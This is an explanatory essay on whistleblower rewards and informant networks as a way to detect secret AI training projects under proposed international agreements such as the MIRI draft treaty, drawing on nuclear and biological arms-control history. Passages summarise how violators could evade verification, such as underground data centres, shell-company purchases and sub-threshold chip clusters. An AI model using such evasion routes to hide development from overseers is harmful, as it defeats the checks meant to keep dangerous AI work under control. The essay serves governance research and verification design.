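# Whistleblower Rewards and Informant Networks for Detecting Secret AI Projects

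## Why would an AI agreement need insiders to report violations?

Researchers in AI governance have proposed international agreements to limit or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, which they doubt anyone yet knows how to control. A government that stops its own developers will want to know that its rivals have stopped too, but a rival might carry on in secret. One proposed way to detect this is a whistleblower programme, an office that receives and investigates reports from people who work in or around a hidden project and offers them protection, money or both.

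A secret AI project is AI training, research or computing capacity that breaks an agreement and that its owners hide from the verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance. An insider is anyone whose work gives them knowledge of such a project, including researchers, the electrician who wires the server hall, the broker who sells the chips and the official who signs off the budget. A whistleblower is an insider who chooses to report a violation to someone able to act on it. The report is called a tip, whether true or false, and a reward is money paid to a person whose tip leads to a confirmed violation or a penalty. An informant is someone an authority recruits to supply information over time, often for pay. An electrician who writes to the verifier once is a whistleblower, but she is an informant if a foreign intelligence service pays her every month to stay in her job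 and keep looking.

### What an agreement would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the full text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

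They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits computing instead. Training is the process that sets a model's internal numbers, and the usual measure of its size is FLOP. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as one multiplication. For hardware, the unit is the H100-equivalent: the speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The main rules are:

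- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can enter. Governments have 120 days to register these clusters.

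Scher and colleagues call the numbers best guesses. The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling.

The draft also bans some research because better algorithms get the same result from less computing, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. If past trends continue, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability will fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a training run that is now forbidden would be small enough to need no approval.

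### What instruments can see, and what they miss

Technical verification means checking compliance with instruments, satellites, chip records or physical inspection. It starts with computing hardware for good reasons, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out. Frontier training needs a great deal of hardware, and inspectors can find and count it because it is physical. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, also makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so verifiers need to start counting in only a few places.

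A government can do some monitoring without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) pairs each such method with a way to evade it. Satellites can detect cooling units and waste heat, but a violator could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Power consumption gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site performs, unless the violator puts the data centre inside a power plant. Customs records show shipments of chips, but not older chips already in the country or chips from a domestic factory. Banks can flag large purchases, but a violator can disguise them with shell companies. Most of these evasions involve more people who could report the violation, such as the workers who build the underground site and lay the pipes.

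Verification is more promising at data centres that a verifier can enter, though experts disagree about how much. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification built into chips would work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Either way, the verifier has to know where a data centre is before special hardware can be installed there.

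Small clusters are the first gap. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic and running at half their top speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The times for larger clusters to do the same work are listed below, with their judgement of how easily a verifier could find a cluster of each size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
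|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Below this size, perhaps quite difficult | About 4 months |
| 16 | Probably challenging | About 2 years |

The worrying rows are those for 1,000 and 100 chips. At 2025 prices, a thousand H100s cost around $31 million, which is little money for a government or a large company, and they could pass the prohibited threshold in under two weeks. Real training runs lose time to faults and to traffic between chips, so they would take longer than the table shows. Even if the run took three times as long, the project would finish in about five weeks, and it is unclear whether an intelligence service would have noticed by then.

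Military sites are also hard to monitor. A satellite can show a new building and a thick power line on an army base, but not what the machines inside are computing, and few armies will welcome foreign inspectors indoors. The MIRI draft partly accommodates this by giving foreign inspectors less physical access at sites that matter more to national security. It also relies on domestic authorities to find the smaller clusters while international inspectors watch. That works when the government wants to find them, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own search. In 2025, they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they saw what was at stake.

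Research is the hardest activity to detect. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), cites an investigation by Barnett into the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those innovations came from work that used less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such clusters would also be legal to own, because the draft allows unregistered clusters up to twice as large, and only using them for prohibited research would break the agreement.

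But the other half of the innovations took more computing, and engineers at AI companies report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A team that wants to advance the frontier therefore eventually has to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. A hidden research group could make real progress, but it would probably have to take a greater risk of being detected to turn that progress into a frontier model.

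Insiders can report things that instruments cannot detect, such as what the machines are for, who gave the order, and which of many ordinary warehouses holds them. Even if a tip proves nothing by itself, it may be enough to justify a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation. Disarmament specialists use the term "societal verification" for this kind of help from citizens, scientists and other members of society, and the MIRI draft includes provisions for whistleblowers. Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance with research limits and ranks whistleblowers first among the eight that target covert projects. That ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and nobody has tested it on a real AI agreement.

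Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could advance frontier AI, few enough for a verifier to reach many of them directly. But he also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems would be easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and relying on them would leave fewer people who know what a project is doing and could report it.

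### Three kinds of violator

Much of the disagreement about whistleblower programmes comes from people picturing different culprits. Scher distinguishes between a state running a covert project, an established and generally law-abiding AI company, and a small group of rogue academics or other researchers with few resources.

The easiest case, or at least the most familiar, is a company that trains an AI model above the legal limit and hides it from its own government. The government wants to find out, its courts can order the company to take back an employee sacked for reporting it, and a fine on the company can pay for the reward. Existing programmes against financial fraud work in roughly this way, and Scher treats the one at the US securities regulator as a direct model. The arrangement fails if the government quietly approves of what the company is doing, because the office that receives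 the tip won't want to act on it.

An insider in a state's secret project lives under the government that has the most to lose from the report. That government runs the courts and the police, and it may treat a call to a foreign verifier as treason. No one can count on collecting a fine from it to fund a reward, either. A useful programme would need a cross-border reporting channel and a way to get the whistleblower out of the country, and Scher suggests guarantees of asylum that extend to the family. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined violator could block its employees from contacting a verifier, physically or digitally, in which case no offer of money would help. A project's size favours the verifier, because a project with thousands of chips in a new building needs contractors, suppliers and guards, and the state has to keep all of them quiet for years.

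In a small rogue group, by contrast, little would stop a member from reporting, and the group's government would gladly protect a whistleblower, but there may be no member who wants to report. Five people who know each other well and believe in what they are doing are unlikely to inform on each other for a reward, and Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small among the ways to defeat whistleblowing. Reports are more likely to come from people at the edge of the group, such as a chip reseller or a former colleague. Such a group also has little money to fine, so any reward would have to come from public funds. Scher expects these groups to make progress slowly, or through a new approach to AI, if they make any at all.

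So a good record against companies would be weak evidence of how well the same programme would do against a defence ministry. That matters because rival governments would worry most about covert state projects.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No binding treaty limits AI training today. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. States have signed one AI treaty since then, which creates an intergovernmental body but does not limit training. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to set up the body, with its headquarters in that city.

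On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding" and that leaves the companies to police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

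The French presidency published a broader text on 9 November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which describes building safe and secure AI as a common responsibility. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

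An engineer who learned today of a hidden training run at ten times the MIRI limit would therefore have no treaty violation to report and no international verifier to contact.

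## Have disarmament efforts relied on citizens and insiders before?

Since the 1940s, arms-control specialists have proposed that citizens report treaty violations to an international body. The main arms-control treaties in force today do not require citizens to report violations, give them an office to report to, or offer them a reward. Insiders have still exposed several secret weapons programmes, usually after many years and at considerable risk to themselves.

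### From Versailles to "inspection by the people"

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted German armaments, and an Inter-Allied Commission checked compliance. In March 1945, Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, wrote in a memo drafted for President Roosevelt that many Germans had been willing to tell the Commission about violations. But Germany used its Espionage Law to try informants publicly and give them heavy sentences, and the treaty had never required it to repeal that law. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, reprints the passage in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*. Szilard hoped that an atomic agreement could appeal to physicists and engineers everywhere for the same kind of help, but only if somebody could guarantee their families' safety.

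Two Americans, working independently, turned this into a general method in the late 1950s. Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum on it in 1956 for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, and a longer chapter in 1961. Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, called his version "inspection by the people" in 1958. The broader term at the time was "non-physical inspection". Bansak (2012) explains that these inspectors would look for what people know, whereas ordinary inspectors look for buildings, chemicals or tremors in the ground. A major evasion needs a large workforce, and Melman argued that a leak from any one of those people would be enough to spoil it. According to WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, both men wanted every disarmament agreement to provide for civil monitoring.

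Bohn's proposal would also require every government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide knowledge of a violation from the international agency. Governments would have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) discusses this alongside a proposal by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who drafted a revised UN Charter with a UN Inspection Service. Their draft would require anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately. The General Assembly would write rules for rewarding people who did so and for giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalise them, directly or indirectly. Clark and Sohn did not say how large the rewards should be.

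Informants would still need a way to get their reports past a hostile police force. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) collects several suggestions. Bohn proposed telephone offices, where people could call anonymously even if the police were tapping the line. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wanted a small radio transmitter in every household, tuned to the international authority's wavelength. Melman suggested the ordinary post. The authority could send itself test letters from all over a country, and any missing letters would be evidence of a violation. Portnoy also preferred the post, because he thought governments would reject the more intrusive schemes.

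### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard published the most detailed reward scheme in 1961, as satire. In Szilard's story *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a research institute that claims to speak for highly intelligent dolphins convenes a disarmament conference in 1987. American delegates complain that no number of foreign inspectors could find hidden Russian bombs if Russian scientists helped to hide them. A Russian scientist then proposes a way for Moscow to reassure them:

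- The head of the government tells the nation that it wants to keep the agreement, that any hidden weapons are the work of overzealous subordinates, and that reporting them is a patriotic duty.
- A whistleblower walks into a local office of the International Control Commission, bringing the whole family, and makes a statement. Every Russian city has at least one such office.
- If the Commission holds that the statement reveals a violation, the Russian government immediately deposits $1 million with it. The government can recover the money by proving that the information was wrong.
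- The whistleblower may take the family abroad. One who stays in Russia reports to the Commission every six months, to show that nobody has arrested or shot them, and collects an instalment each time.
- Arresting or shooting a whistleblower is itself a violation, and anyone who reports it earns another $1 million.

The American delegates like the plan and offer to adopt it too, but say the Treasury would have to exempt the award from income tax. A million dollars in 1961 would be roughly $11 million today.

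A government might pay people to expose its violations of Szilard's agreement because any of the great powers could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The agreement therefore didn't need to list inspection rights, because a government that wanted to keep it alive had to find its own way to convince the others that it wasn't cheating. Paying whistleblowers was a fairly cheap way to do this. The scheme fits a government that is honest but can't prove it, or one that doesn't fully control its generals. A government that had ordered the violation itself would have much less reason to pay, although refusing to make the deposit would strongly suggest to the others that it was cheating.

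Szilard's characters also raise some good objections. One is that if Russia kept some legal rockets and moved them on trucks, their locations would be legitimate secrets that a large reward might tempt people to reveal. The conference's answer is to put international inspectors on every legal launcher, so a worker who sees one without inspectors knows it is illegal. Registering large computing clusters, as the MIRI draft requires, would help AI workers in the same way. A technician who found a thousand chips in an unregistered building could tell that the cluster was illegal without knowing what it was computing. Registration would not help with forbidden research on clusters small enough to be legal.

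The Americans accept that the scheme would uncover violations, but they still doubt that their own government would abandon the agreement even after a serious one. That doubt is harder to answer, and whistleblowers who share it have little reason to risk their lives.

Congress was already offering rewards for nuclear tips before Bohn wrote his memorandum. Under the *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act*, which dates from 1955, the government can pay up to $500,000 for original information about nuclear weapons or material that someone has illegally brought into the country, made or acquired. The Attorney General decides who gets a reward, and rewards of $50,000 or more need the President's approval. Another section of the U.S. Code allows foreigners who earn a reward to get visas and permanent residence for themselves and their immediate families. The law is still on the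 books, but the ceiling would have to be about $6 million to match its value in 1955. The law also deals with the easier case, in which the government paying the reward wants to catch the violator.

International interest did not last. In September 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to make whole populations inspectors. Portnoy recounts that Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time, but his reply committed him to nothing and no agreement followed. Later in the decade, the Cold War intensified and reconnaissance satellites arrived. Bansak notes that verification specialists then focused on what satellites could see.

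### Would people actually report?

In 1958, the American Institute of Public Opinion and its foreign affiliates asked people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India about inspection by the people. Clear majorities in all six countries wanted to make it a duty to report attempts to make nuclear weapons secretly, and at least half of the respondents said they would personally report them. Across the whole survey, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing to report, against 69% of other people, a difference Rotblat considers significant. Scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples, so the 84% comes from a fairly small group, but they are the people most likely to know about a violation.

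These numbers are easy to overinterpret, and Portnoy found a flaw in the wording. Pollsters asked people whether they would report "someone" in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, and some may have pictured a criminal or a rogue general rather than their own government. The question was also hypothetical and mentioned no risk of prison, and all six countries were democracies. A 1964 Norwegian survey also found overwhelming support, but that is weak evidence about a closed state.

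Portnoy thought a reporting system would need four things to work:

- Enough people must be willing to report violations.
- They must have a secure and readily available way to contact the authority.
- They must be likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one.
- The authority must be able to find out whether a report is true.

He expected willingness to be the hardest to secure, and he doubted that rewards would do it. Probably no one could deliver the money, or protect the whistleblower's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. He didn't think a legal duty would be enough either. When the law requires people to report but their government plainly wants silence, most will do nothing, especially if circumstances have changed and the violation now looks justified.

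Portnoy had more confidence in persuading people that the agreement served their country. He cited a 1968 study of arms treaties between the world wars, which found that states mostly kept the agreements they had negotiated and broke the ones imposed on them, however elaborate the inspections. Publicity for the agreement would also make cheating harder, because a government that has spent years telling its scientists that violations harm the nation will have more trouble recruiting them for one.

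How many people would know of a violation depends on what the agreement forbids. In 1971 the superpowers were discussing a freeze at more than 1,000 missile launchers on land and 500 at sea. Neither side could have built enough extra missiles to matter without many thousands of people knowing. If they had banned nuclear weapons altogether, a small group of scientists and politicians could have broken the ban with three or four bombs in suitcases. A small group could likewise secretly break an AI agreement that banned clusters of a hundred chips.

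A large workforce also doesn't guarantee that many people know what they are building. The V-2, a relatively simple German rocket of the Second World War, had more than 80,000 parts, and someone who machined one of them might not have known what it was for. Governments can make this worse by compartmentalising the work, so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Melman proposed advertising warning signs, such as particular machines or unusual temperature requirements, in technical journals so that workers could recognise what they were contributing to.

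Insiders can learn of a weapon earlier than satellites and seismometers, which detect it once somebody tests or deploys it. Researchers and factory workers know about it when their government has spent less on it and might still back down. Portnoy suggested trying citizen reporting on missiles that carry several warheads, since a satellite can't count the warheads inside. The reports would have supplemented a ban on testing. The superpowers did not try it, and their 1972 agreements left such missiles unrestricted.

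### Rotblat's clause

Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had no viable programme. He revived the idea after the Cold War, in 1992 and 1993, and called it societal verification. He argued that a verification system that is 90 to 95% effective is good enough for most weapons. But a ban on all nuclear weapons needs one that is close to 100% effective, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. He didn't expect instruments alone to reach that level.

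He therefore wanted reporting to become a legal right and duty in every country. He also proposed watchdog groups of scientists, which would keep a register of experts and notice when one of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. Another warning sign was a laboratory that hired more young engineers than its stated purpose required.

Rotblat was wary of paying whistleblowers. He didn't object to covering their expenses, and he accepted that a reward might be useful in some cases. But he thought that people should report out of moral obligation, and that money could encourage false reports. To discourage hoaxes, he suggested ignoring anonymous tips and penalising people who lied deliberately. Ignoring anonymous tips could drive away the best sources, since the International Panel on Fissile Materials observes that many insiders will only provide information if they can hide their identity.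 One compromise would be for the verifier to know the whistleblower's name but keep it from the inspected party, though this only helps if the whistleblower trusts the verifier to keep a secret.

Rotblat acknowledged the general view that citizens in dictatorships would not report much. He replied that a dictator would face an unpleasant choice, using Iraq under Saddam Hussein as his example. Refusing to join the treaty would look like a declaration that Iraq wanted the bomb, and would bring sanctions. Joining would mean accepting international monitoring offices in Iraq, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This seems too optimistic to me about what frightened people would do, since secret police can watch the door of a monitoring office.

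A group of lawyers and scientists wrote many of these ideas into the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that the United Nations circulated at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia. Article VII would require people to report violations to a new international agency, even if national secrecy laws or their employment contracts forbade it. States could not arrest or prosecute anyone for giving the agency information, and employers could not discriminate against them. A whistleblower in danger at home would have a right to asylum in every other member state. Someone who had taken part in a violation might escape punishment by confessing before the agency heard about it from another source. This could matter a great deal in a secret project where most witnesses are also participants.

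The draft would also let the agency's executive council compensate people who provided important information, but this provision is in square brackets, which usually mark text that drafters have not settled. Whistleblowers would have to report before knowing whether they would be paid, whereas under Szilard's proposal they would have known the amount in advance.

No state is bound by the model convention. When governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, they considered a "Rotblat clause" with reporting mechanisms and protections but did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had no formal channel for individual scientists to report violations when the International Panel on Fissile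 Materials examined the question in 2009. The closest working precedent is the International Criminal Court, which is outside arms control. Anyone can send its prosecutor information about genocide and other grave crimes, and the court has a unit that protects witnesses.

### From whistleblowers to public data

Smartphones revived interest in societal verification around 2012, but also changed what many people meant by the term. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that the motion sensors in phones and tablets could together detect the tremor from an illegal nuclear test. She also pointed to a 2009 contest in which the US defence research agency DARPA moored ten red weather balloons around the country and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours by giving people an incentive to recruit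 others as well as to look for balloons. The contest is decent evidence that money can mobilise strangers quickly, but the balloons were in public view and reporting them carried no risk of prison.

*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, used the term for a process in which states and international organisations analyse information that individuals and expert groups already produce, such as satellite photographs and social media posts. It said explicitly that this should not depend on asking citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies. That makes the idea safer and more acceptable to governments, but it also excludes the most useful sources on hidden AI projects, the people who know what the computers are doing.

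Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, argues that today's efforts have drifted from the original idea and that states have co-opted them to serve American and Western interests. In a later paper, she, Glaser and Mian add that most of the analysts and resources are in the United States and Western Europe, so the analysts tend to examine countries that Washington already distrusts. Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account, whereas these analysts study photographs of other countries.

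The criticism from developing countries is more practical. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim disagreed about how much could be done. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of India warned that participants might anger officials even if they broke no law, and that encouraging them could be irresponsible in some countries. She added that many people in former colonies see arms control as a tool of Western domination and may not want to help. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim of Malaysia thought suppliers would be easier to recruit than the general public, because engineering firms want to protect their reputations and avoid criminal penalties. Rajagopalan replied that many small Indian firms already ignored security laws.

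An AI agreement would probably run into both problems. If people in one country see the agreement as a rival's attempt to hold their country back, fewer of them will report violations, whatever the reward.

### What insiders revealed about secret weapons programmes

Insiders have spoken up even without a Rotblat clause. Mordechai Vanunu worked from 1976 to 1985 as a technician at Dimona, the site of Israel's secret nuclear weapons work. He was one of roughly 150 people, out of about 2,700 who worked there, who could enter the underground plant that separated plutonium. Israel had begun building Dimona in the late 1950s, and American intelligence had already believed since the late 1960s that Israel could make bombs. Vanunu gave photographs and production details to the *Sunday Times* in London. Experts who studied them for the newspaper estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more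 than most outsiders had assumed.

Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the story appeared in October 1986. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, ten of which he spent in solitary confinement. Israel released him in 2004 but did not let him leave the country. Rotblat and other supporters considered Vanunu a prisoner of conscience, and money does not seem to have been his main motive. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu hadn't exposed a treaty violation, and the programme continued.

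The Soviet biological weapons programme did break a treaty, and it is the most discouraging of these cases. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but from the mid-1970s it ran much of its programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ around 30,000 people. When Ken Alibek joined in 1975, he learned that the work violated the convention. He also heard that the United States had a secret programme of its own, so he had no difficulty doing the work, which he found technically interesting. He had the knowledge that Portnoy's system requires but no wish to report it. The manager of a secret AI project could easily tell new staff the same story about a rival.

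Western governments already had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they badly underestimated the programme's size. They learned how large it was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. His information led Britain and the United States to press Soviet leaders in private and to visit several sites in 1991, but Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States that year and supplied much more detail. Neither man was responding to an advertised reward, though both gained safety and new careers.

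Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries, which employed tens of thousands of people, though far fewer worked on biological weapons. Iraq had started its biological weapons work in the mid-1980s and hid it through four years of UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. By the time Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, the inspectors had worked out from import records that Iraq was hiding something, and Iraq had admitted a few weeks earlier that it had made biological agents.

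After Kamel left, Iraqi officials also admitted that they had put these agents into weapons, and they led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm. They seem to have acted mainly because they feared what he would say. Kamel had fallen out with Saddam's family and was not seeking a reward. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 with a promise of pardon, and gunmen from his own clan killed him within days. He had also told the inspectors that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. This was largely true, but in 2003 it carried less weight than the false claims of an informant code-named Curveball.

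In 2002, a year or two after construction began, an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The information may not have come from an insider. The International Panel on Fissile Materials finds credible evidence that a foreign government had obtained it and used the group to release it. Nobody has publicly identified an original source, so any such person's motives, payment and fate are unknown, and there is no reliable public count of the workforce. The announcement was still valuable because IAEA inspectors visited the site within months.

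Money mattered most in the case of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had led his country's enrichment work. From the late 1980s his network of perhaps a few dozen traders, engineers and companies sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One of its suppliers was a Malaysian precision-engineering firm, the sort of business that Jamal Khaer Ibrahim had in mind. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production there, was secretly working with the CIA.

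American officials later told *The New York Times* that the agency had paid Tinner, his father and his brother as much as $10 million. Intelligence services had other sources on Khan, so it is hard to say how much the Tinners added. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Switzerland held Tinner in custody for about four years while it investigated his part in the smuggling. He was a paid informant rather than a whistleblower who came forward for a reward, and he worked in a business that people had joined to make money, so he probably resembles a chip smuggler more than a researcher in a government laboratory.

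### Programmes that kept their secrets

A list of famous defectors makes insiders look more reliable than they are, because it omits programmes that never leaked. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before President F.W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993. About 1,000 people had worked on the programme over the years, and none seems to have exposed it publicly, though foreign governments had suspected it since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Iraq's nuclear programme of the 1980s employed thousands of people, and the IAEA did not detect its hidden facilities until after the 1991 war.

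The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because intelligence services protect their best sources and some insiders who reported a secret programme will never become known. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the American public and from Germany. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its main weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, mostly out of political conviction. Anyone relying on newspapers from 1944 would have thought the project had been kept completely secret. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain classified, so these examples can't provide a success rate.

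These insiders also lacked the protections that Szilard and Rotblat wanted. None had a treaty that made reporting legal, a safe office to visit or a published reward, and more of them might have come forward sooner if they had. Speed matters a lot for AI because a thousand-chip cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in a few weeks, whereas Biopreparat operated for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. An insider who hesitated for six months might be reporting a model that already existed. The tip could still stop the next training run, but the verifier would then have to find and secure every copy of the first model.

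## What do proposed AI agreements offer people who report a secret project?

Five proposals published between 2024 and 2026 would give AI whistleblowers some of the protections that Szilard and Rotblat wanted for nuclear ones. The first, by Wasil and colleagues, includes a short list of ways to encourage reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) briefly covers whistleblowers in a long catalogue of verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how employees could report a violation while a hostile government watched them. Scher and colleagues then put whistleblower protections into treaty language in the MIRI draft, and Scher addressed them again in 2026.

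| Proposal | Whom it covers | Where they report | Protection | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Employees, contractors and local residents | Secure, anonymous channels | Legal support, job protection and cooperation between countries | Yes, for verified information |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | People who report violations of an agreement | Channels that withstand intense state surveillance | Guarantees such as asylum | Not mentioned in the entry on whistleblowers |
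| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Employees of AI developers and their suppliers | In person, at a building that the verifier secures | Confidential visits of equal length, and asylum or refugee status | Possible, if someone can confirm the tip independently |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Anyone with relevant information, plus relatives and close associates | An international technical body or any member government | Ban on retaliation, void confidentiality contracts, asylum and safe travel | "Incentives", with no mention of money in the treaty text |
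| Scher, 2026 | People who know of secret AI projects | Secure channels, including anonymous ones | Anonymity, and asylum that extends to the family | Yes, on the model of the US securities regulator |

The main practical difference between the proposals is how much help they need from the accused government. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing, along with satellites and customs records, as a method a country can use without the suspect's approval. An anonymous channel, a payment made abroad or a new home in another country can be offered without that approval, but job protection and legal support depend on the accused government's own courts. Baker and colleagues accept that a whistleblower programme could run without the inspected party's cooperation, but their own reporting channel requires that cooperation.

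Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes highly feasible and think a country could set one up in less than a year. It seems plausible that a country could pass a law and open an office in that time. But they also want a channel that withstands intense state surveillance, which would be much harder to build.

In an appendix to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rate different ways of finding hidden chips. They consider whistleblower programmes very useful for checking on other countries, at every cluster size from 100,000 chips down to 16. Satellites get that rating only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. They consider whistleblowers only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory. Foreign inspectors gain more from a tip because they have fewer other ways to get the information.

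These ratings describe how valuable a tip would be, but the historical cases suggest that tips about state projects are hard to get. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about getting tips on AI projects. They argue that governments would only sign such an agreement if concern about AI were widespread, and that some insiders would then probably be concerned too. However, the manager of a secret project would presumably try to hire people who don't share that concern.

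### What Article X would protect

Most of the MIRI draft's whistleblower provisions are in Article X. It would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the coalition of member states or any single member. The violation can be actual, attempted or planned, so someone who sees an order for undeclared chips can report it before the chips arrive. Employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials all qualify. The article also covers reports of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction.

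"Good faith" usually means that the person honestly believed the report, so someone who makes an honest mistake should still be protected. But the information must also be credible, and the draft doesn't specify who judges that. An electrician who saw locked racks and armed guards, but not what the machines were running, couldn't be sure before reporting that she would be protected.

Governments would have to prevent retaliation, which the draft defines broadly to include dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, criminal charges, cancelled visas, imprisonment and violence. The same protection extends to relatives and close associates who helped with the report or are in danger because of it. Otherwise, a government that can't punish a whistleblower abroad could punish her relatives instead.

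The MIRI draft would void contract terms that limit protected reports, including those in non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Companies would lose their usual legal means of silencing employees. The provision would do less for someone in a state laboratory, because secrecy laws probably also require her to keep quiet. Unlike the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, the draft doesn't explicitly override such laws, so a whistleblower on trial for revealing state secrets would have to argue that the prosecution was retaliation, probably in a court run by the government she had reported.

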